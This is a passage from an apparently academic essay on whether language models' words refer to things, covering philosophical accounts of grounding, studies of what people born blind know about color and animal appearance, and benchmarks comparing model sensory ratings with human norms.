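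Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this tradition to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They point out that the words in a model's input have histories, which makes the input more than a collection of shapes. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that spelled "Einstein", it would not refer to anyone, because nothing would connect it to Einstein. When a model produces the same word, a chain of uses leads back through its training text to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that such a history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

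The weak point is Kripke's condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. It isn't clear that a language model intends anything. A weaker condition would require only that new speakers not change how the word is used. Models would usually meet this condition, but so would a parrot that repeats "Napoleon", and few people would say that the parrot is talking about the emperor. The weaker condition therefore needs a further requirement that distinguishes the model from the parrot.

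### Two conditions for being about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* offers such an addition without assuming that models have intentions or understand anything. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world independently of how people interpret its output. They published the final version in February 2026, almost three years after the first.

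"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding can explain how a system's words refer to things. It objects that sensorimotor grounding only links one representation to another, and the same objection applies to the other three kinds. Communicative grounding works only if the speakers' thoughts already mean something, and epistemic grounding works only if the stored facts already do.

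Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of referential grounding from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function. Their standard example is a group of nerve cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. These cells meet two conditions:

- **Causal-informational.** The cells' firing carries information about edges because edges cause it, much as smoke carries information about fire. The rest of the brain also uses this information.
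- **Historical.** The cells have the *function* of carrying the information. A thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it still exists. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is their function.

The second condition is needed because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Smoke from a theater's smoke machine doesn't misrepresent the presence of fire, because smoke has no function that it could fail to perform. But a cell that fires at an illusory edge has failed to perform its function, so it misrepresents what is in view.

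### Contact through other people's words

A text-only model can meet the causal-informational condition only indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world shapes the structure of writing as well as its vocabulary. For example, people tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

They add that people often have only indirect contact with the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. On this view, a model's words can refer to uranium in the same way, through what the model learned from people.

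The strongest objection is that this is the wrong kind of causal link. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) calls this link inherited ancestry and contrasts it with the live connection between an animal and its surroundings. An edge-detecting cell normally stops firing when the edge leaves view, but a finished model doesn't change when a town elects a new mayor. Floridi and colleagues similarly say that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital.

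This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer. A sailor who has spent months at sea may also have an outdated belief about who is mayor, but that belief is still about the town. A text-only model is unusual because *all* its links to the world are indirect. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on people differs substantially from the biological case.

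### What does training select for?

The historical condition is harder to meet. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's *proximate* function, but they argue that training can also give internal states *ultimate* functions that depend on the world.

Their main argument concerns the stage of training that uses people's ratings. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. When asked what angle to hold a kitchen knife at on a whetstone, the model produces one answer of 15 degrees and another of 60. The judges choose the first, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like it more likely. This strengthens the internal states that carry correct information about blades, because they help produce the preferred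 answers. Carrying that information becomes their function, so if the model later answers 60 degrees, it has made a mistake about knives. The states have this function even if the model is inaccurate, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough for a system's words to refer to things. Many different sentences can describe the same situation. A hundred sentences can convey that a knife is blunt, and any of them might lead to a remark about torn tomatoes or the need for a whetstone. A model needs less capacity to predict these remarks if one internal state registers bluntness than if it memorizes every sentence. As evidence, they cite a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It formed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered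 that record, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Most text isn't bound by rules as strict as those of a game, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found the first argument odd because it makes a marginal later stage of training decide whether a model's words mean anything, even though nearly all of the model's abilities come from the earlier stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are separate, since many animals too simple to produce impressive output have internal states that are about the world.

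Cojocariu objects, more convincingly, that a model's states seem to have the function of tracking what the people who judge its answers believe, and that any connection to the world belongs to those judges. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks. But a model is rewarded when a person approves of its answer, so if the judges believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favor that answer.

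The strength of this objection depends on how the judges decide. If they look up the answer or try the advice on a real knife, their approval depends on more than their opinions. Schoolchildren also learn about uranium partly from teachers' marks, and nobody concludes that their thoughts about uranium are really about the teachers' beliefs. Some training doesn't need anyone's approval. For example, a model that writes programs may be rewarded only if the program passes its tests. This removes the objection for words about code and files, but not for words about knives.

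If the two conditions are right, cameras and robotic bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP has access to images, but it is a poor candidate for reference because its training rewards it only for matching pictures with captions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that a robot can perform. SayCan's developers didn't retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. Developers do train models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA on robot actions that achieve physical goals, and that training can select states because they help the robot handle objects.

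### Is borrowed grounding a defect?

Floridi and colleagues think models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults written sources and interprets them. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model produces text, and the person interprets that text. People can also check the world through experience, and the model's route has no equivalent. The model benefits from the work writers did to connect words to things, but Floridi and colleagues say that inheriting this connection is not the same as possessing it.

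They also define when the model's route works. For a person in situation *h*, let P<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) the set of claims in the model's answer. The model succeeds when

P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

which means that every claim in the answer is also one that the person could have drawn from the sources. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. So did a customer service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that answered a question about programming, even though the answer was correct, because nothing in the company's material supported it. The definition therefore measures faithfulness to sources and not truth. A model that repeats an error from its sources passes.

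Floridi and colleagues argue that failures are inevitable because an ungrounded model can't check its output against the world. But some checking is possible without direct contact. Historians who never met Napoleon still catch errors about him by comparing documents, and a model can do that too. Floridi and colleagues also set an extremely strict standard for grounding. They say that even a robot with cameras only processes representations of the world and doesn't experience it. Human brains also receive the world as coded signals, namely nerve pulses, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why those pulses provide access to the world when a camera's signals do not.

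Harnad is less strict about machines. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, he writes that a language model that was also an independent robot would have a chance of grounding its words if it could learn to recognize and handle enough of the things they name. His objection to text-only models, as in the dictionary argument, is that grounding can't all be indirect. Even a blind person relies on their own experience of other things to understand a sighted person's explanation of color.

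The disagreement is about whether the speaker must have had some direct contact with things in the world. A model's chain ends with people who saw and held knives, but Harnad requires some of the contact to be the speaker's own. Putnam's example shows that the speaker needs no expertise with the particular thing, but Putnam had seen plenty of trees, so it doesn't show that a speaker could refer without any direct contact. For reference alone, the case for Harnad's requirement is weak, because a chain can lead back to elms whether or not the latest speaker has ever seen a tree. The requirement is more plausible for understanding, which is Harnad's main concern.

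Borrowing makes shared mistakes harder to catch. If every source makes the same mistake about elms, someone who can recognize an elm may notice it by looking at one, but a text-only model can detect it only if the mistake conflicts with something else the model has read.

### Does using a text depend on reference?

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what models gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence that they understand language. We can also ask how much grounding helps a model use the knowledge in a text, and a thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière suggests that it helps little. They imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained one. They conclude that its words would refer to nothing, because its states have no history of learning or selection. But it would give the same advice about sharpening a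 knife as the trained model, and if both controlled identical robots, it would sharpen the knife equally well. So if reference depends on history, a system could in principle get all the practical value out of a text while its words referred to nothing.

In practice, a model will never give useful answers by coincidence. Real models give useful answers because people who dealt with the world wrote their training text, and on the causal-historical account, that history also lets the models' words refer. Reference and usefulness therefore tend to occur together, though neither causes the other.

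Acting is different under Harnad's theory, because he ties grounding to the ability to recognize and handle things. A system that could carry out everything in its manuals would therefore already meet much of his standard. But Harnad also accepts that people can learn from an ungrounded model. Cojocariu goes further and says that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If that is right, a lack of grounding need not be apparent when a system states what a text contains, infers what it implies, or describes how to apply it.

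People are often in the reverse situation, able to refer to a thing but not to act on it. If someone had asked Putnam to cut down the elm in a garden and spare the beech, he would have understood the request but had to guess which tree was the elm. A text-only model is in this position with every object. Its word "blade" may refer to blades in general, through a long chain of writers, but sharpening a particular knife also requires finding that knife's edge.

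## What do people born blind know about the visible world?

People born blind have never seen a color, but they hear and read what sighted people say about colors all their lives. They are the closest human equivalent of a system that learns about a sense only through language. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought they would learn very little this way. In his view, a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the sentence but believe that "yellow" described how marigolds feel, and so draw the wrong conclusions from it.

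### Words for seeing

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children use words like "look" and "see" in *Language and Experience* (1985). Kim, Elli and Bedny summarize the findings in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). Young blind children understood that a person can look without seeing. A blind four-year-old named Kelli knew that physical objects have colors but ideas don't, and that people can perceive color only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. Kelli could have memorized that milk is white, but she is less likely to have memorized that ideas have no color, because adults rarely say so.

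Blind children seem to learn visual words more slowly. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) used parents' reports to compare 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. Some blind children said words for things they couldn't perceive before turning two, but blind children were less likely than sighted children to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see".

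By adulthood, the difference has nearly disappeared. Blind adults know that staring is long and intense while peeking is brief, and that a flash is brighter and less steady than a glow. Bedny and her colleagues (2019) asked blind and sighted people to judge the meanings of words like "twinkle" and "sparkle", and the two groups' answers correlated at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What animals look like

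Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what blind adults know about animals that most of them have never touched. They recruited 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. The blind participants read the animals' names in Braille, and the sighted participants read them in print. All participants ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color.

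The two groups' average rankings for size and height were nearly identical, although individual blind participants departed from them more often. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones said elephants are bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked these two animals above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

For the sorting tasks, the researchers counted how often people put each of the 435 possible pairs of animals in the same pile, then compared the counts.

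| Dimension | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted individual with sighted group | Blind individual with sighted group | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The three middle columns are correlations. The last column measures how consistently sighted people described their piles. It gives the chance that two descriptions picked at random use the same word. If eight people call an animal gray and two call it brown, the chance is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 0.64.

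The blind and sighted groups agreed least about color, even though it was the easiest dimension to put into words. Sighted participants put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white pile, and the pig and the flamingo in a pink pile. The blind participants made no such piles. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering statements like "elephants are gray", they should have done best on color.

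Kim and colleagues therefore proposed that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers doesn't need to be told that ostriches have feathers. This kind of inference works badly for color, because polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common except being white.

The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 percent of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The blind participants did better than the sighted ones on sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Fifty-five percent of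 the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do. Most of the sighted participants said skin, and only 20 percent said scales.

### Do blind people infer or remember?

People often don't mention an animal's usual color, even when they could easily name it. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals. For 23 of them, the color mentioned most often was not the usual one, and only a quarter of all the color mentions gave the usual color. People say "white elephant" because white is unusual for an elephant, and they rarely mention that elephants are gray.

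This seriously weakens the argument from color, since blind people can't remember descriptions they have never heard. But it doesn't explain why they chose the giraffe, or why so many said that hippos have fur, which people are unlikely to have told them.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan offered another explanation in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They tested a simple program that learns word vectors from text and has no built-in procedure for inference. The vectors partly matched blind and sighted people's judgments about animals' shape, texture and color, and also reflected which animals are related.

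In their *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge, but maintained that people use it to make inferences. They pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the program, which made mistakes that people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers. That is reasonable evidence that people don't work like this program, but it was far simpler than a modern language model, so its mistakes don't show how much a learner could get from word patterns.

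The two explanations are also compatible. Ostarek and colleagues note that a blind person must first learn that an ostrich is a bird, and probably learns this from language.

### Knowing facts about color and understanding color

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested knowledge of particular colors separately from understanding of how color works. All the sighted participants said bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

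The researchers then asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same color. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. This is hard to reconcile with Locke's prediction. If the blind participants had thought color words described texture, they should have expected two cars to match, since the paint on most cars feels similar.

The participants might have heard people talk about the colors of cars and stop signs, so the researchers also asked about invented objects. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* describes these as items from a remote island, such as a spiky green gem and a yellow gadget. Both groups expected natural objects of the same kind to match in color more often than manufactured ones whose color had no function, and their ratings did not differ reliably. The participants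 could not have remembered the answers, so they must have applied general ideas about why things have the colors they do.

Blind and sighted people also explained the colors of real objects in similar ways, citing natural processes, social conventions and the maker's intentions. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that conversation conveys an understanding of color better than it conveys arbitrary color facts. One possible reason is that people can learn a general principle from many different conversations but may never learn the color of a banana if nobody mentions it.

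So the blind participants were better at inferring than at stating. In other cases, blind people can state a fact about color but don't use it. Kim, Elli and Bedny describe an earlier study in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider color when judging how similar objects such as fruit were, even if they knew that bananas are yellow.

### How the brain stores visual concepts

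Brain scans can test whether the brain needs visual experience to develop its normal organization of concepts that people usually learn through sight. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) scanned 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people while they listened to pairs of words and rated how similar the meanings were. In both groups, part of the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain, responded more to animals than to places. The left middle temporal gyrus, which responds strongly to verbs, also had a similar pattern of activity in both groups for verbs about light, such as "sparkle".

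These regions can therefore develop their specialization without sight. But blind and sighted people may still differ in some of what they know about animals. The two groups' similarity ratings shared 87 percent of their variation for mouth actions such as biting, but only 47 percent for mammals and 37 percent for birds.

The difference is clearer for color. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) describes two imaging studies that looked for brain activity reflecting how similar colors are to one another. In sighted people, the researchers found this activity in V4, a part of the visual cortex that processes color. In blind people, they found it only in regions associated with abstract knowledge.

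This fits the *dual-coding* account, in which the brain stores knowledge from language separately from knowledge gained through the senses. A sighted person would have two records of red, one from seeing tomatoes and another from hearing and reading about them. A person born blind would have only the second, but could use it to work out that red is more like orange than like blue.

If the account is right, people can get a usable concept of color from language without having a sensory one. But the scans don't show whether people need the activity in either region to understand color words. Comparing the groups is also difficult because the visual cortex of people born blind often takes on other functions. Ostarek and Bottini note that it responds to language, so the same region may do different things in blind and sighted people.

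### Where the details differ

Three studies from 2025 examined more than what people say about objects. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to convey words using only gestures. Both groups were about equally likely to produce a gesture for things they could handle, such as a spoon, but blind people were less likely to produce one for animals and for objects such as bridges. They also traced outlines and imitated animals less often.

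Blind people may have found some gestures difficult because they had never seen others make them, even if they knew what the objects looked like. That wouldn't explain why they mimed spoons as well as sighted people did, unless handling an object is easier to mime. The participants also listed features of the same objects in writing, which doesn't depend on gesturing. Blind and sighted people's lists had a lot in common but differed in detail, especially for animals.

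Touch also seems to play a larger part in blind people's concepts than in sighted people's. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses. Researchers have also given this task to language models. The average rating for sight was 4.09 among blind people and 4.36 among sighted people, which was not a reliable difference. The average for touch was 3.35 among blind people and 2.74 among sighted people, and blind people gave higher touch ratings for every category except animals.

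The similar ratings for sight are less impressive than they look, because the question was about what people in general experience. A blind participant could answer correctly by knowing that sighted people rely on their eyes. The ratings for touch are harder to explain this way, because both groups answered the same question.

Dutriaux and Bottini tested whether blind people connect seeing with touching. Blind and sighted participants memorized phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands either on a table or behind their backs. Both groups remembered fewer of the action phrases with their hands behind their backs. Posture affected memory for the seeing phrases only in blind people, as the researchers had predicted, although blind people remembered these phrases better with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of the predicted effect. Their understanding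 of "see" may involve their hands, but the experiment doesn't support the original explanation of how.

Language can convey even associations that seem purely visual, though often in a weaker form. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 blind and 46 sighted people whether red or yellow is heavier. The reported statistics imply that 42 sighted people and 31 blind people chose red, compared with 23 expected by chance in each group.

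### Are blind people like text-only models?

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Having many colors would help half of the objects do their job. For example, many colors help a fairy tale book hold a child's attention but do little for an instruction manual.

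All three gave more colors to the objects for which color was useful. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of the sighted reference group and at 0.50 with GPT-4's. The researchers also compared the difference between the objects in each pair, such as the fairy tale book and the manual. On this measure, GPT-4 correlated more strongly with the blind group (0.60) than with the sighted group (0.23), and the correlation with the sighted group was not reliably above zero.

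The explanations differed too. A sighted participant said the fairy tale books in their house were colorful, while a blind participant said such books are for children and colors get children's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but when asked about the manual it referred to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Its explanations may therefore reflect how people explain things rather than how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues say GPT-4 might have learned general ideas about color or relied on memory of a huge amount of text. They describe this version as trained only on text, but OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could also accept images, so it may have had some visual training.

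Blind people also have many advantages over a text-only model. They can feel the shape of a cup, hear a dog approach and walk around a room. Even their understanding of color draws on this experience. They know from touch that an object has a surface, and from living with other people that a bright toy might interest a child. A blind child can also hold up a sock and ask what color it is, and the answer links the word "red" to a particular object. A text-only model has to learn about surfaces, children and socks from text, just as it does about color.

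People born blind may also be helped by an inherited brain adapted to a world of animals, which a language model doesn't have. If the precuneus responds to animals in people who have never seen one, they may have acquired that response through language, but evolution may also have prepared the region for this role.

However, a model has the advantage of learning from far more text than any person could read, so a fact that a blind person has never heard may appear thousands of times in its training text. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the color of aardvarks and pink as the color of axolotls. Blind people's difficulty with animal colors is therefore a poor guide to what will be difficult for models.

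The studies of blind people rule out the claim that a person must have a particular sense to understand what it reveals. People who have never seen anything can distinguish a flash from a glow and reason about the colors of unfamiliar objects. But they still have other senses, so the studies don't show that someone could understand the world without any. No study of people could settle that question, because a person without any senses couldn't hear, read or feel words.

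## How well do text-trained models know how things look, sound and feel?

A text-only model has no senses, but it can answer questions about what people see, hear and feel. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words numerically, for example by scoring how strongly they experience thunder through hearing. They publish the average ratings, known as *norms*, for thousands of words. Researchers can give a model nearly the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's.

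### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words, using two sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting the meaning is and how easy it is to picture. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, people were asked how much they experience "flower" by smelling and by moving the torso.

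GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Questions about how much "you" experience something kept producing replies that a model has no body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings" for the models. As a result, the people reported their own experience, while the models predicted what people experience.

The researchers first compared ratings one dimension at a time. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. But people also disagree with one another, so the researchers then tested whether a model's ratings were further from a person's than another person's were. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model's were further away.

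| Model | Trained on images | General dimensions (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The sample sizes don't explain the drop. The researchers compared 22,730 pairs of people on each general dimension, but only 105 on each sense and 196 on each kind of movement. Small differences are easier to detect in large samples, so matching people was hardest on the general dimensions, where the models still did best.

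Matching a person's ratings is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because individual ratings are noisy. A model that guesses people's average rating will often be closer to each person than people are to one another. This may be why GPT-4's ratings for sight, touch and hand actions agreed with a person's ratings more closely than another person's did.

The second measure, *representational similarity*, compares which items two systems treat as similar or different. Suppose a person rates "lemon" 5 for taste and 0 for hearing, "lime" 4 and 0, and "thunder" 0 and 5. If we plot the ratings as points, lemon and lime are 1 apart, and lemon and thunder are about 7 apart. A model that also puts lemon near lime and far from thunder matches the person's pattern, even if all its ratings are lower than the person's. Xu and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of words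 and correlated each model's distances with each person's.

For the two OpenAI models, this correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for body movements. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and body movements. The study describes a gradual decline from general to sensory to motor knowledge, but on this measure the decline appears only in the OpenAI models, and nearly all of it is between sensory and motor knowledge.

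Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may describe their movements less often than what they see or hear, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings fit both explanations. More detailed writing about movement would help a text-only model if the first is right, but might not if the second is.

### Did training on images help?

To test whether images helped, Xu and colleagues calculated how closely people's ratings on each of the 18 dimensions followed their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 mostly on the dimensions closest to sight, and this closeness accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM 2.

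This pattern is better evidence than an overall improvement, because a merely larger model might improve on everything. But GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in size and in other parts of its training, and the developers haven't published enough to separate the causes. Gemini was also trained on images, but it didn't match people on any of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result is evidence that GPT-4's advantage did not require images.

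Newer ratings show how much difference size can make. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. Five concerned the senses, such as color and sound, and one concerned self-motion. These are the correlations with people's average ratings for seven of the models, with sizes in billions of weights where the developers publish them:

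| Model | Trained on images | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | No | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The larger Llama model's answers about the senses agreed well with people's, while the smaller model did worse than chance. Neither had trained on images. The text-only Qwen3 model did far better than the vision model of the same size, although the two differ in more than their use of images. The words and questions differed from those in the 2025 study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results are strong evidence that text contains enough information to predict most of people's sensory ratings, and that the performance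 of 2023's text-only models was a poor measure of how much sensory information it holds.

Larger models were still weak on movement. They were no better than smaller ones at rating self-motion, and some of the leading models were among the worst. This result covers only one dimension, so it may partly reflect how the models interpreted the question.

### Answering questions about the senses

A rating is an indirect test of knowledge. Few people could say whether "flower" deserves a 3 or a 4 for smell, but people know which flowers smell strongly. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge with 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it and which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The models received the questions only as text.

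The study included six pairs of models in which developers had built a vision model directly from a text-only one, a much better comparison than GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The researchers compared four of the pairs on these questions, and the vision models scored 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher, or 2.3 on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 86 percent for a group of graduate students.

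On questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, where guessing would score 25 percent, the students scored 88 percent and the text-only version of Qwen2 with 72 billion weights scored 86 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 90 percent. GPT-3.5, which had not matched people on any sense in the rating study, scored 78 percent. But on questions about sight, no model scored above 61 percent, while the students scored 85 percent.

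This doesn't mean that text describes sight worse than the other senses, because many of the visual questions ask what happens to a shape when someone folds, turns or cuts it. For example, if the numeral 3 is cut in half horizontally, which way does the opening of the bottom half face? Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up", but the answer is "left". Someone may well have written that frying is noisy, but probably nobody has written which way the bottom half of a 3 opens. The spatial questions therefore test whether a model can infer facts, while many of the others come closer to testing whether it can state them. The models also did better on questions about color than on those about shapes and bodies.

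Training GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on part of the benchmark raised its score on the remaining questions from 58 to 79 percent, but it still averaged 67 percent on the three spatial categories, compared with 91 percent for the students. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The small gain from images is less likely to be out of date, because it comes from comparing models of the same generation.

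Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models' word vectors placed each of 349 sensory adjectives closer to a synonym than to an opposite. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest at 72 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Several models placed "sharp" closer to "blunt" than to "honed". Writers use "sharp" and "blunt" in the same sentences about knives, while "honed" is rarer, so a system that learns from context can easily treat opposites as near-synonyms.

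### What the ratings leave out

The way researchers ask for ratings can hide what a model knows. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, asked GPT-4o mini for Lancaster ratings one word at a time. Its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. Its representational similarity to people across all 11 dimensions was only 0.19. Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, also found that models struggled when given the original Lancaster instructions.

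Wu and colleagues then trained the model on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others, and the similarity rose to 0.72. Training it instead on only the sensory ratings of Dutch words raised the similarity to 0.58 in English and also improved the model's ratings for movement. One of the test words was "shouter". Ratings of other words can teach a model how people use a scale from 0 to 5, but not that a shouter is loud and uses their mouth, so the model must have learned that in its earlier training.

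The researchers conclude that the extra training reorganized the model's internal representations. But they measured only the model's ratings, which would also improve if it had just learned to express information it already contained. Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses barely improved the ratings, which fits this simpler explanation because those questions don't teach the model how to use the rating scale.

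*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) found a similar problem with 695 words that children learn early. The models often ranked the words in nearly the same order as people did, but spaced their ratings differently. They also rated all grammatical words as abstract, while people considered "in" more concrete than "of".

All four models, including two text-only versions of Llama, correlated above 0.82 with people's ratings of how easily a human body can interact with the thing a word names. Every correlation was below 0.45 for how exciting a word is, which needs no particular sense. So the results don't divide neatly into bodily and other knowledge. A model can match people's ratings of how easily a body can interact with a cup without matching their ratings of how much "cup" involves the hand.

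Ratings may also overstate what models know, because the norms are published and a model may have been trained on them. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, looked for signs of this in ratings of 390 words on 11 properties, such as pleasantness and humor. The published averages have several decimal places, but the models mostly answered in whole or half numbers, even when the prompts allowed decimals. Their ratings also agreed less with people's on properties that people find ambiguous, whereas memorized averages should be just as accurate for those properties. This is reasonable evidence against simple copying, although few of the 11 properties have much to do with the senses.

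A model can't have memorized ratings for words that don't exist. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used learned representations of words to predict how strongly people would associate made-up words with each sense. The predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste, but not reliably for smell or touch. But made-up words don't name anything, so people could judge them only by sound and spelling. The result concerns what words suggest, so it is weak evidence about knowledge of objects.

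### Listing whatever comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave models a task that, unlike a rating task, doesn't mention a sense in the question. They asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. They tested whether models and people used each category for the same nouns.

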